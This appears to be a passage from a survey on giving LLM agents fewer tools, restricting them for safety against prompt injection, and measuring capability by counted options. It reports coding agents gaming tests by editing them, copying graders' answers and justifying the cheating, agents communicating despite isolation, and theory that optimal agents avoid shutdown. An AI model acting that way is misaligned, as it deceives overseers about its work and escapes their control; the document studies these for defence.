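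$$\log_2 \frac{N}{K},$$

and it got nothing if the tool was missing. With 370 tools, finding the right one in a list of five earns 6.2 points and in a list of 50 earns 2.9. Each doubling of the list costs one point. The reward doesn't depend on which tool Claude then chooses, so the program never learned how much a longer list would actually harm Claude's choice.

Even so, most of the tools in a very long list are unnecessary. In another test, a version of the program that searched further showed about seven tools on average and included the right one 90.3% of the time, compared with 90.8% for a fixed list of 50.

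### A short list of the wrong tools

Agents often need several tools in sequence, which makes shortening the list harder. To move a dentist appointment, for example, an agent must search the calendar for the appointment's ID and then use it to update the entry. Tools for creating and deleting appointments look relevant, but using them would be a mistake.

Babu and Iyer (2026), in *ToolChoiceConfusion*, tested four models on 102 simulated tasks of this kind, involving calendars, email and files. The full collection had 100 tools. They compared six ways of choosing which ones the model saw at each step:

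| Tools shown at each step | Average number | Tasks completed | Wrong choices per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 83% | 1.25 |
| Best 5 by keyword | 5 | 61% | 2.36 |
| Best 10 by keyword | 10 | 72% | 1.93 |
| Those the agent has the information to use | 5.7 | 65% | 1.98 |
| All those still needed for the task | 1.9 | 99% | 0.03 |
| Only the next one needed | 1 | 99% | 0.01 |

Three of the five shortened lists led to worse results than the full list. A keyword search can keep tools that only sound relevant and drop the one the task needs, in which case even a perfect model would fail.

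The two successful methods used a program with a record of what information each tool required and produced. The program worked out the shortest chain of tools from the starting information to the goal, then showed the model either the whole remaining chain or only its next link. When the model sees one tool and is told to choose exactly one, it can only fill in the details. The program has already solved most of the problem, so the 99% mainly measures the quality of the program's plan. Babu and Iyer had also built the tasks so that each had one intended chain and every tool behaved predictably.

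The models differed greatly in how much they needed this help. With all 100 tools, Claude Sonnet 4 completed every task, while the older and smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku completed 48%. Showing only the next tool raised Haiku's completion rate to 94%. It also eliminated a few of Sonnet 4's wrong choices and cut its tokens per task from 24,858 to 1,819.

Babu and Iyer acknowledge that showing a single tool would be too strict if a tool failed or the program misjudged the situation. They suggest adding a few tools for diagnosis and recovery when that happens. Open-ended tasks would be harder still, because the program needs a clear goal to work out the chain.

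### When a longer list helps

Strong models sometimes do better with tools they don't strictly need. K, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025), in *InData*, had models answer questions about data files using 100 simple tools, each of which did one thing, such as filtering rows or calculating an average. An easy question took a few calls, while a hard one often took more than 15. The researchers then repeated the test with only the tools that appeared in a known solution to each question:

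| Model | Easy, needed tools only | Easy, all 100 | Hard, needed tools only | Hard, all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 92.0% | 98.3% | 79.2% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 90.1% | 94.5% | 70.4% | 77.7% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 92.5% | 97.3% | 64.1% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 87.6% | 93.7% | 59.2% | 58.7% |
| xLAM-3B | 56.0% | 46.1% | 4.6% | 1.9% |
| xLAM-1B | 42.8% | 11.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

K and colleagues attribute the large models' gains to flexibility. A model may find a different route from the one in the known solution, or need an extra tool to recover from a mistake. For example, a model that gets a column's name wrong can use another tool to list the columns, but a solution without that mistake would not include that tool.

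The comparison somewhat favours the full list of 100 tools for gpt-oss-120B and Qwen3-Next-80B, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of those two models had already solved with tools and some hints. But gpt-oss-20B was not used to select the questions, and it did better with the full list at every level of difficulty.

The small models struggled with the long list even though developers had trained the xLAM models specifically to call tools. Hermes-7B, another model trained for tool use, answered 43% of the easy questions when given only the needed tools and none when given all 100. A developer could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same list depending on which model they tested.

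Useful tools can also fail to help. *InfoMosaic-Bench* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on questions that required finding and combining information, and gave them specialised tools in addition to web search. The extra tools improved results on questions about maps and videos but worsened them in medicine, in finance and on questions that crossed several fields. The questions were built from the output of these same tools and excluded any that web search alone could answer, so an agent that used the tools well should have gained in every field. In 22.4% of failures, the agent had chosen the wrong tool or used the right one incorrectly. *Eta Given Delta* (2026) defines a tool's utility by its effect on the correctness of the agent's answers, which can be negative.

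The effect of adding tools may level off as the list grows. *OverAct* (2026) measured the number of unnecessary calls agents made when given between 4 and 48 tools. The number rose up to 24 tools and then barely changed, which the study attributes to the later tools having little to do with the task. Irrelevance cannot be the whole explanation, because in a second test, where every added tool was related to the task, unnecessary calls rose between 10 and 15 tools but not significantly between 15 and 20.

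### What GitHub and Vercel changed

GitHub Copilot is a coding assistant that can call tools to search, edit and run a user's code. GitHub reports that its default list in one code editor had about 40 tools, and that agents with the full list ignored instructions, misused tools and made unnecessary calls. The company cut the list to 13. The shorter list raised the success rate on programming tests by 2 to 5 percentage points with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In live use, responses finished an average of 0.4 seconds sooner.

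The agent can still use the other tools. GitHub sorted them into four groups, such as tools for testing and tools for web pages, and the model sees only a short summary of each group until it opens one. Opening the wrong group wastes time. When asked to fix a bug and merge the result, the model often looked through search tools, documentation tools and local version-control tools before it found the merge tool.

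GitHub added a program that compares the user's request with each tool's description by meaning and shows the agent in advance the tools it is most likely to need. In the company's tests, the agent could already see the tool it needed 94.5% of the time, compared with 87.5% when a language model chose the tools and 69.0% with the fixed default list.

GitHub reported these figures for its own product, and the cause of the improvement is somewhat unclear. The company credits the gain of 2 to 5 points to the shorter list in one place, and to the list and the new routing together in another. It doesn't give separate scores for each test and model.

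GitHub's later experience shows that the number of tools isn't always the problem. *Better tools made Copilot code review worse* describes how the company's engineers gave Copilot's code reviewer a better-maintained set of tools from another product. The old set had four tools for listing folders, searching and reading code, and the new one had three that did the same jobs. Reviews became more expensive and caught fewer problems.

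The cause was the instructions that came with the new tools, which suited an assistant exploring a whole project. The reviewer therefore searched widely and read large amounts of code, whereas a human reviewer would start from the proposed change and look up only what it affects. After the engineers rewrote the instructions to follow that pattern, the new tools cost about 20% less per review than the old ones, with no loss of quality. Similar instructions did not help the general assistant, which often has to explore broadly. As with the unnecessary weather tool, the text around the tools affected how the agent approached its task.

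The web-hosting company Vercel made a more drastic cut to an agent that answers employees' questions by writing database queries. The agent had 18 specialised tools for steps such as finding tables and checking the query. Vercel removed all but two, leaving one tool that runs database queries and a command line that lets the agent read files and run programs. According to ZenML's *Simplifying Text-to-SQL Agents by Removing 80% of Tools* (2025), the agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100%, and the average time per question fell from 275 seconds to 77.

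The test had five questions, so the improvement in success was one more right answer. An agent with a true success rate of 80% would get all five right in about a third of such tests. The reported average of about 12 steps for the old agent is also hard to interpret. Its worst question took 100 steps, which alone would bring the average over five questions to at least 20. ZenML adds that Vercel may have moved to a stronger model at the same time, and that Vercel sells the software the agent runs on. Vercel also uses the story to promote a webinar on how too many tools confuse language models.

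InData provides better evidence for the general idea, because the same models also answered the questions by writing Python code. On the hard questions, gpt-oss-120B got 94.0% right with code and 69.6% with the 100 tools, and all 15 models in the study did better with code. The comparison somewhat favours code, because K and colleagues kept only questions on which several models' programs agreed. They barred code from the main test for security, so the gap also roughly measures how much that restriction lowered accuracy.

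Vercel's approach also depended on good documentation. The agent could find what it needed because the company had already described its data clearly in ordinary files. Vercel warned that with badly labelled data, the agent would only produce bad queries faster.

*How Foundational Models Became Superhuman in Bash* (Schmid, 2026) describes a similar experiment with newer models. Schmid rebuilt a coding agent with only a command line and a tool for viewing media, and found that it completed about as many tasks as before. This is one developer's impression, but it suggests that strong models may no longer need separate tools for reading and editing files, and that removing those tools doesn't necessarily make them more accurate.

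### Tool search and newer models

Anthropic and OpenAI both let developers give a model many tools without putting every definition in the prompt. In Anthropic's version, the model starts with a search tool and a few others that the developer expects it to need often. When the model needs another tool, it searches, and the system adds the definitions of the three to five best matches. A bad search can miss the right tool, as the keyword lists in ToolChoiceConfusion did, but here the model can notice the mistake and search again.

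Anthropic states that Claude becomes significantly worse at picking the right tool once it has more than 30 to 50, and that having it search for tools usually cuts the space their definitions take up by more than 85%. However, each search adds a step, and Anthropic says it is usually faster to show Claude all the tools when there are fewer than about ten.

Newer models seem to gain less accuracy from tool search. *Advanced tool use* reports that in Anthropic's internal tests, tool search raised accuracy from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for the later Opus 4.5. The gain fell from 25 points to less than 9, but Opus 4.5 also made fewer errors without tool search. Searching eliminated 49% of Opus 4's errors and 42% of Opus 4.5's, so the long tool list was still nearly as harmful in proportion.

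OpenAI's results point more clearly to a shrinking effect. *Introducing GPT‑5.4*, from March 2026, compares tool search with showing the model every tool on 250 tasks from the MCP Atlas benchmark. According to Scale AI, which made the benchmark, it has 220 tools. Accuracy was the same either way, although searching used 47% fewer tokens. GPT-5.4 scored 67.2% there, so it had plenty of room to improve if the long list had been hurting its accuracy.

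Caldwell and U report that, in experiments with Copilot users, tool search also cut the tokens in a typical user's session by 9% with GPT-5.4, 11% with GPT-5.5 and 18% with Claude models. The company checks that such changes don't reduce the share of tasks completed, but the published results for tool search mostly concern tokens and waiting time.

A strong model can still choose badly from a long list when the options are hard to tell apart, as GPT-5.4 did in the previous section's diagnosis test. Tools usually have more distinct names and purposes than diseases with similar symptoms. The evidence therefore suggests that a list of a couple of hundred well-described tools no longer makes the strongest models much less accurate, though it still adds expense and time. Models released since GPT-5.4 may handle even longer lists.

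That conclusion is about the difficulty of finding the right tool. It may not apply to models that mistake a tool for a limit on their job, since in tests by Paturi and colleagues the strongest Gemini model lost a third of its answers while a much smaller model from another company lost almost none.

### Shown tools and reachable outcomes

The number of tools in the prompt can fall without any change in what the agent is able to do. An agent's reachable outcomes are everything it could bring about with its options, however few or many tools it is shown. The cases in this section differ widely in how they affected these outcomes:

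| Change | Tools shown | Reachable outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot's default list | 40 to 13 | The same, since the agent can open the other groups |
| Tool search | Hundreds to a handful | The same, if the search finds the right tool |
| Vercel's data agent | 18 to 2 | Probably more, since a command line can run many programs |
| A list of five from a search | 370 to 5 | Fewer |
| Only the tools in a known solution | 100 to a few | Fewer |
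| Only the next tool needed | 100 to 1 | Far fewer at each step |

Copilot's agent and agents with tool search benefited from a shorter list of tools and could still reach the same outcomes. Shortening the list in this way saves computation and gives an agent fewer chances to choose the wrong tool. Whoever the agent works for gets better answers or lower bills and gives up little.

When the agent did lose reachable outcomes, the result depended on whether the tool list was based on knowledge of what the task required. The planning program in ToolChoiceConfusion had exact information about those requirements, and its very short lists worked. The keyword search, which had much less information, did worse than no filter. In InData, the researchers knew one way to answer each question, but the large models still did better when they could try others.

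Hiding a tool can make an agent less likely to use it, even if the tool remains available. GitHub found that each attempt to open a group of hidden tools takes time and sometimes fails, so an agent may settle for a visible tool that does the job less well.

A command line is one tool that can do the work of many specialised ones. Copilot's 13 core tools include a command line. If GitHub deleted the other 27 tools instead of grouping them, the agent could still use it to run a project's tests or download a web page.

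## Restricting deployed agents for safety

An agent with access to a command line can run a project's tests, but it can also delete the project or send its files to a stranger. Before granting this access, a principal has to consider the worst the agent might do with it, and may decide not to use the agent at all if it could do great harm.

### A trust game

Suppose a company can delegate an important job to an agent, or keep the job and ask the agent only for advice. The agent then either cooperates or betrays the company to serve its own interests. The company is the principal, and the first number in each cell is its payoff:

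| | Cooperate | Betray |
|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 10, 10 | 0, 20 |
| **Keep the job** | 6, 2 | 4, 4 |

The agent gets more by betraying in both rows (20 against 10, and 4 against 2). The company can work this out, so it keeps the job, and each side gets 4. If the company sees that the agent can no longer betray, it delegates, because delegating gets it 10 and keeping the job gets it 6. Each side then gets 10. Both sides gain from this restriction, unlike in a game of chicken, where a driver who throws away her steering wheel gains at the other driver's expense.

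The agent gains only if the company knows about the restriction. If "betray" disappears and nobody tells the company, the company still keeps the job. The agent can then only give honest advice, so the company gets 6 and the agent's payoff falls from 4 to 2.

If the company thinks the agent will cooperate with probability p, delegating is worth 10p and keeping the job is worth 6p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 2p, so delegating is better when p exceeds a half. This threshold rises with the damage a betrayal could do. If a betrayal after delegation left the company with −100 instead of 0, p would have to exceed 104/108, or about 96%.

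Even an agent that would never betray anyone can gain from losing the option to do so. Suppose the company thinks that only 40% of agents are trustworthy. Delegating is then worth 4 to the company and keeping the job is worth 4.8, so the company keeps the job and a trustworthy agent gets 2. If the company can see that the agent is unable to betray it, it delegates and the agent gets 10. But if the company already trusted agents enough to delegate, the restriction would take 10 from an agent that planned to betray it, and only the company would gain.

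Distrust of this kind can also be costly outside the model. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) describes an experiment in which people played five economic games and cooperated less when they knew ChatGPT was making the other player's decisions. They expected it to be selfish, and their caution lost both sides money.

The game makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the agent's aims conflict with the company's, that the company knows the payoffs and can see which options are gone, and that the agent can lose "betray" without losing anything it needs for the job. Real language-model agents often do harm because an outsider has tricked them, rather than because their own aims conflict with the company's. The outsider then gains from the betrayal, but the company has the same reason not to delegate.

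*When will AI surpass us at being limited?* (Grace, 2026) gives several reasons why others may prefer a less capable partner. Someone who can't break a promise can make commitments that others believe. People whose faces reveal their feelings are easier to trust, and someone who can't easily change character is easier to predict. Limits also reduce how much damage a partner could do. A company might prefer a human accountant to a very capable AI system because it can be sure the human couldn't hack its accounts.

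Permissions can limit the damage an AI accountant does, but they can't stop a model from lying smoothly or switching personas, since those abilities are part of the model itself. Grace adds that these benefits of being less capable all involve other creatures, and knows of no situation in which a creature alone in the universe would gain from it. The student who finished her course only because of a deadline looks like a counterexample, though arguably she lacked the ability to keep to a plan.

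In the game, the restricted agent is safer and does as much useful work as a willing one could. A real restriction that makes an agent safer can also make it better or worse at its task, depending mainly on whether honest work ever requires the removed options.

### Choosing tools before reading untrusted text

An agent that reads email or web pages will come across text written by strangers. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in that text, such as a request to forward a security code, hoping the agent will follow them. Language models cannot reliably tell instructions from information, because both reach them as text.

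*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests such attacks with 97 tasks in four simulated settings: an office, a chat service, a travel agency and a bank. Combining the tasks with different attackers' goals gave 629 cases. One of the defences tested was a tool filter, in which the model lists the tools the user's request needs before it reads anything untrusted, and loses all the others. An agent asked to summarise emails keeps the tool for reading them but not the one for sending them, so an email can no longer trick it into sending anything.

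The results for GPT-4o, one of the strongest models at the time, were:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 50.0% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool call | 27.8% | 67.3% |
| Tool filter | 7.5% | 56.3% |

The filter's benefit may be even larger, because another table in the paper lists the undefended attack rate as 57.7%. Under attack, the filter made the agent safer and probably better at its task, though each completion rate has a margin of error of about 4 points. Repeating the request, which removed no options, helped the agent complete more tasks but stopped far fewer attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues expect that an attacker could defeat this defense by telling the agent to ignore later instructions as well.

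In 17% of the cases, the tools needed for the task were also enough for the attack. For example, an agent that has to pay a bill must be able to send money, which may be what an attacker wants it to do. If the filter stopped every other attack and did nothing in these cases, attacks would succeed about 0.17 × 47.7% = 8.1% of the time, close to the 7.5% observed. The filter therefore seems to have stopped nearly all the attacks that removing whole tools could stop.

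Planning ahead helps much less when the agent keeps all its tools. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026), attacks on four models succeeded about 91% of the time when the agents decided each step as they went, and 79% when they first wrote a plan. The attacks differed from AgentDojo's, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but the small improvement suggests that the filter worked mostly by removing tools.

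### Permission for each action

The tool filter is a simple form of least privilege, the computer security rule that a program should have only the access it needs for its job. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that the rule is hard to apply to agents because nobody can list in advance what a language model will need, since it can do almost any job, unlike an ordinary program. Most agents can therefore use all their tools at any time, and providers advise people to switch tools on by hand as needed.

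Newer systems decide whether to allow each action separately. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) places a gate between the agent and its tools. To use a tool, the agent submits the details of its request and a purpose, and the gate checks them against rules a person has written. If the request passes, the gate issues a permit that soon expires. In a banking example, the agent may send money only after checking the balance, and only to pay a bill or make a payment. Each permit covers one transfer and lasts 30 seconds.

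The gate also checks where the recipient's details came from. If they appear only in text a stranger could have written, it blocks the payment. This handles many cases that defeat a tool filter, because the agent can still send money, but not to an account it found only in a planted message.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested the gate on a later version of AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another set of prompt injection attacks. The table shows results without and with the gate. "Clean" tasks contained no attack:

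| Test and model | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Change in clean tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% to 5.1% | 73.6% to 74.9% | −3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% to 0% | 75.7% to 75.0% | −7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% to 8.6% | 74.1% to 69.9% | −3.9 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% to 0% | 73.0% to 69.9% | −2.0 points |

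On AgentDojo, the restricted agents were much safer under attack and performed almost as well on their tasks. On clean tasks, they were also safer but performed worse, with GPT-5.4 completing seven fewer of the 97 tasks. Each result comes from a single run, so chance may explain part of the difference. *Indirect Prompt Injections* found flawed success measures and programming errors in AgentDojo and similar tests, which is another reason to give little weight to differences of a point or two.

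Whether losing seven tasks in 97 is acceptable depends on how common attacks are. If one task in 100 contains an attack, GPT-5.4's AgentDojo figures imply that the gate prevents about 0.33 successful attacks per 100 tasks and loses about 7.1 completed tasks. The gate is then worthwhile if a successful attack does enough harm to outweigh the benefit of about 21 completed tasks. If only one task in 1,000 contains an attack, that threshold rises to more than 200 completed tasks. Preventing the theft of a customer database would easily justify the gate at either rate, but preventing an unwanted calendar entry wouldn't.

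Some of the downside may come from how the gate treats an agent after refusing its request. Each agent has a trust score that starts at 0.8, falls by 30% after every refused request, and recovers by 1% of the remaining distance to 1 after every normal action. The example rules for the bank require a score of at least 0.8 to send money. A single refusal lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.56, and the agent then needs about 79 normal actions before it can send money again. This is sensible if the agent is under an attacker's influence, but an honest agent that makes one clumsy request is blocked for just as long.

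Results depend heavily on the quality of the rules. Progent, an earlier system, had the model write its own rules for each task. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, it stopped about as many attacks as AGENTCAP but completed only 68.0% of clean tasks, compared with 78.4% for AGENTCAP and about 81% without a defence. Its rules often allowed only the details the model had anticipated, so it blocked legitimate actions that involved other details. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote AGENTCAP's rules after reading the descriptions of the test's tasks, an advantage that a company serving unpredictable customers wouldn't have. They also haven't tested the gate against attackers who adapt to it.

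The effect of safety restrictions on task performance varies widely between systems. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) presents SEAGENT, an access-control system that makes agents safer and still lets them complete as many tasks as unprotected agents. IsolateGPT, an older design, lowered task success by up to 34%. When several agents worked together, SEAGENT raised their success rate by up to 10.7% and cut their token use by more than 38%.

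The system in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) made its agent safer but less useful. It cut the attack success rate from 98.3% to 7.7%, but it also refused 20.4% of legitimate actions, or 11.1% after a case-by-case review. A baseline that relied only on a prompt to Claude Opus 5 blocked one of 30 legitimate actions but let through 53 of 59 attempts to get around the rules. The two tests used different cases, so they allow only a rough comparison between telling a model not to take certain actions and preventing it from taking them.

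### Coding agents and their tests

A coding agent can fail the people it works for even when no one is attacking it. Developers usually check an agent's work by running tests, small programs that compare what the code does with what it should do. An agent trying to pass the tests may find a way to do so without solving the problem.

To measure how often this happens, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, changed the tests for real programming problems so that they contradicted the written instructions. They told the agents to follow the written instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop if the two conflicted. An agent could then pass only by cheating. The main experiments used 349 problems from SWE-bench, a collection of bugs from real software projects. Zhong and colleagues compared three levels of access to the tests, and also measured how often agents solved the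 original problems, where an honest solution was possible:

| Access to the tests | Cheating on the impossible problems | Success on the original problems |
|---|---|---|
| Read and change | 54% for GPT-5 | High |
| Read only | Lower, but not eliminated | About as high |
| Hidden | Near zero | Lower |

Making the tests read-only made the agents safer without clearly hurting their performance, since an agent doing honest work doesn't need to change the tests. It worked especially well for Claude Opus 4.1, which had mostly cheated by editing tests, and less well for models that cheated in other ways. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but made the agents worse at the original problems, because programmers also use tests to see exactly what the code should do. Part of that drop may not be a real loss, because Zhong and colleagues found that some successes on the original problems also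 came from cheating, which hiding the tests would have prevented.

Limiting agents to one attempt also reduced cheating but made them slightly less successful. When agents could try again after failing, their average success on the original problems rose from 80% to 83%, but cheating on the impossible ones rose from 33% to 38%.

Adding an option worked better for some models than removing one. Zhong and colleagues let agents end a task by reporting that the problem needed human attention. Without this option, an agent that noticed the contradiction had to keep working and receive more reports of failed tests. With it, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with only a small loss in performance on the original problems, but Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

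Developers could instead leave everything accessible and look for cheating afterwards. When Zhong and colleagues gave two Claude models records of successful cheating on the SWE-bench problems, the models recognised between 42% and 65% of the cases, so a developer who relied on such a check would miss at least a third of the cheating. Some agents had given plausible technical reasons for their cheating.

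Restrictions also help on tasks that, unlike impossible problems, have an honest solution. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks that they could complete properly or by a shortcut. Limiting which files the agents could reach cut the share of runs with a shortcut from 6.5% to 4.1%, and further protections cut it to 0.8%. Task success did not fall. One agent had copied answers from a folder meant for the grading program, but it solved the task honestly once it could no longer reach that folder.

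Some models in Thaman's study almost never took shortcuts on the standard tasks but took them more often on harder versions. A developer who has only seen an agent do easy work therefore has limited evidence that the agent doesn't need the restriction.

Clear instructions can be enough to stop some newer models from cheating. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in as many as 34.5% of runs, depending on the prompt, but in none of 88 runs when told not to read the folder with the grading material. GLM-5.2's rate fell from 44.9% under one prompt to 3.4% under a stricter one. An instruction leaves the agent free to use the files for honest work, but the developer has to rely on the agent to follow it.

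*What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026), a guide for people who design such tests, advises against limiting an agent's permissions because agents waste time dealing with the limits, which makes tasks harder in uninteresting ways. It also insists on keeping the answers where the agent can't reach them, and cites an audit in which more than 15% of the tasks in five public tests could be passed by cheating. These positions are compatible because an agent may well need permission to install a program for honest work, but it rarely needs the answer key.

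### Needs that nobody foresaw

All these restrictions depend on someone knowing what a legitimate task requires. One AgentDojo task is to invite a colleague named Dora to a chat service, using the email address on her website. The agent can tell in advance which tools it needs, but it can't know the address until it reads a page that an attacker might have changed. A check that accepts addresses only from trusted sources must either treat the website as trusted or block the task.

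In other tasks, the agent learns which tools it needs as it works. If a user asks it to deal with everything in an inbox, one message may require a payment and the next a flight booking. A tool filter has to select the tools before the agent has read any of the messages. If it removes a tool the agent needs, the agent can't finish, and if it keeps every tool, it offers no protection.

Standard tests contain few tasks that require an agent to change its plan as it works. *AgentDyn* (2026) counts only six among AgentDojo's 97. A defence that forces the agent to follow its first plan can therefore score well on AgentDojo and still fail in ordinary use. The small losses in AGENTCAP's tests might likewise be larger on more open-ended work.

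One way to handle such tasks is to let the agent ask for more access when it needs it. In *Pincer* (2026), a second model acts as a "digital twin" of the user and decides whether to grant each request. This approach was considerably safer than the other defences in the study, and agents got the access they legitimately needed about as often. However, the other defences used two to five times as many tokens as an undefended agent, and the digital twin added a further two to three times on top. About half of the tokens it added came from the twin's reasoning, which might shrink if the system turned repeated decisions into standing rules.

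### Users who approve everything

A simpler alternative is to ask the real user, but nearly all of the requests they see will be harmless. Suppose a gate stops 92% of harmful actions and 11% of legitimate ones, roughly the rates in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, and sends everything it stops to the user for review. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, the user will see about 119 legitimate requests for every harmful one.

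A user who has approved a hundred harmless requests in a row has little reason to read the next one carefully. If the user approves everything, the agent can still cause the same outcomes as before, only more slowly. The user may also be blamed for an action they approved without reading, and Dworkin described such blame as one of the drawbacks of having a choice.

Users are more likely to read approval requests carefully if the gate sends fewer of them. If it stopped only 1% of legitimate actions and still caught 92% of harmful ones, the user would see about 11 legitimate requests for each harmful one. The gate could also require approval only for actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments and deletions. Some harmful actions would go through without approval, but the user could undo most of them.

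### Restrictions that exist only on paper

In August 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents had communicated with one another although they were supposed to be isolated.

A principal who wrongly believes an agent is restricted can be worse off than one who knows it isn't. In the trust game, a company that knows the agent could betray it keeps the job and gets 4. A company that wrongly believes the "betray" option has been removed delegates the job and gets 0, while the agent gets 20. Because the agent gains from this mistake, a self-interested agent would have a reason to hide any gap it finds in the restriction.

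Developers can easily leave gaps by accident, for example by removing an agent's email tool but not its command line. AGENTCAP includes a program that checks the rules themselves for mistakes before the agent starts work. For a customer-service agent with eight permissions, the program checked all 28 pairs and confirmed that the agent could never have access to sensitive data and an outside channel at the same time. It also found two conflicting rules that made it impossible to delete a customer's record.

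A check of this kind covers only actions that go through the gate. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao assume that nothing can bypass it, but that depends on the computer and network the agent runs on. To test the assumption, someone has to try to bypass the gate on the working system, and try again whenever the agent gets a new tool or a stronger model. People other than the principal also need to know the result, because an agent that escapes its limits can harm those who never chose to delegate anything to it.

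## Measuring capability by counting options

Before deciding how tightly to restrict an agent, its principal needs to know how much the agent can do. One approach is to count the agent's options. Economists and computer scientists have developed exact measures of this kind, but three of them never fall when an agent gains an option, so those three miss every case in which an agent does better by losing one.

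### Counting the menu

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked how to rank menus by the freedom they offer. They started from three axioms. First, any two menus with one option each offer equal freedom, since neither leaves anything to choose. Second, two different options offer more freedom than one of them alone. Third, adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which offers more freedom.

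These axioms leave only one possible ranking:

$$A \text{ offers at least as much freedom as } B \quad\text{exactly when}\quad |A| \ge |B|,$$

where |A| is the number of options in A. To see why, suppose a traveller can take only a train, and another can take only a bus. Their menus tie. Adding a ferry to both means that train and ferry tie with bus and ferry. Swapping one option at a time in this way shows that all menus of the same size tie. A train and a bus together beat the train alone, and adding the same extras to both sides shows that a longer menu always beats a shorter one.

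Pattanaik and Xu called the principle of measuring freedom by counting options naive. It gives a traveller choosing between a red bus and an otherwise identical blue one as much freedom as a traveller choosing between a bus and a train. Ryan (2012), in *Freedom of Opportunity*, surveys later attempts to improve on it. One groups similar options and counts the groups, so the two buses count as one. Another treats options as points in space and also considers how wide an area they span. Ryan distinguishes the extent of freedom from its value, and a simple count measures only the extent, so a worthless option raises it as much as an excellent one.

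### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. It measures how much an agent can influence what it will later observe, so two actions with the same result count as one. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, defines it as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings:

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S').$$

Here A is the agent's action and S′ is its sensor reading afterwards. I(A; S′) is the number of bits of information the reading provides about the action, and the maximum is taken over all probability distributions for choosing the action.

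*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) explains that when results are certain, an agent that can bring about N distinguishable states has log₂ N bits of empowerment, and an agent whose actions do nothing has zero. A robot facing four corridors that lead to four different rooms has 2 bits. If two of the corridors lead to the same room, it has log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Empowerment is lower when actions are unreliable. A robot with two buttons has 1 bit if they always work, but only 0.53 bits if each button has the other's effect one time in ten.

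The figure also depends on what the sensors record. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this explicit by including a sensor that selects which parts of the world the agent is trying to control.

An extra action can't lower empowerment, because the maximum already covers the case where the agent never uses it. But empowerment doesn't depend on whether the outcomes are good, so the robot still has 2 bits if its four corridors lead to four different bad outcomes.

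### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, added goals to the calculation. Their measure, which they write in capitals as POWER, is how well an agent could do on average if its goal were random and it pursued that goal perfectly:

$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big].$$

The goal R gives every state of the world a reward. V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can collect starting from state s, where each reward is multiplied by γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step the agent has to wait for it. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent can no longer affect it. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

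Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An agent stuck in one state forever gets ½ per step on average. If it can choose between two states and stay in the better one, it gets ⅔, and with n states it gets n/(n + 1). The table compares the three measures for an agent whose options all lead to different, certain outcomes:

| Options | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|
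| 1 | 0 bits | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.67 |
| 4 | 2 bits | 0.80 |
| 8 | 3 bits | 0.89 |

POWER resembles Kreps's formula for a person who doesn't yet know her future tastes. Both average the best available value over possible goals, so POWER depends on which goals are likely. For example, an agent that only ever wants to be in a certain dead end has the most POWER there. Turner and colleagues dealt with this by reassigning the rewards among the states in every possible way. They proved that if one state offers a copy of another's options plus some others, the first state has more POWER than the second in at least as many of these reassignments as it has less.

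Turner and colleagues concluded from similar arguments that, in many environments, most goals make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open and avoid being shut down. Their theorems concern perfect agents, and they wrote that they did not yet understand when seeking POWER takes power away from others.

### Chicken as a test

In the game of chicken, a driver who visibly throws away her steering wheel loses the option to swerve, and her expected payoff rises. All three measures fall:

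| Measure | Can swerve or drive on | Can only drive on |
|---|---|---|
| Number of options | 2 | 1 |
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| POWER, if her goals concern only her own car's path | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Expected payoff | −0.1 | 1 |

The measures go wrong because they treat the other driver's behavior as fixed. He drives on one time in ten when she has a steering wheel, and the calculation keeps that rate the same when she loses it. Including a second agent doesn't necessarily solve this problem. For example, *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) measures a person's empowerment alongside a robot by averaging over what the robot does under a given policy. That average doesn't show how the robot would behave if the person had fewer options.

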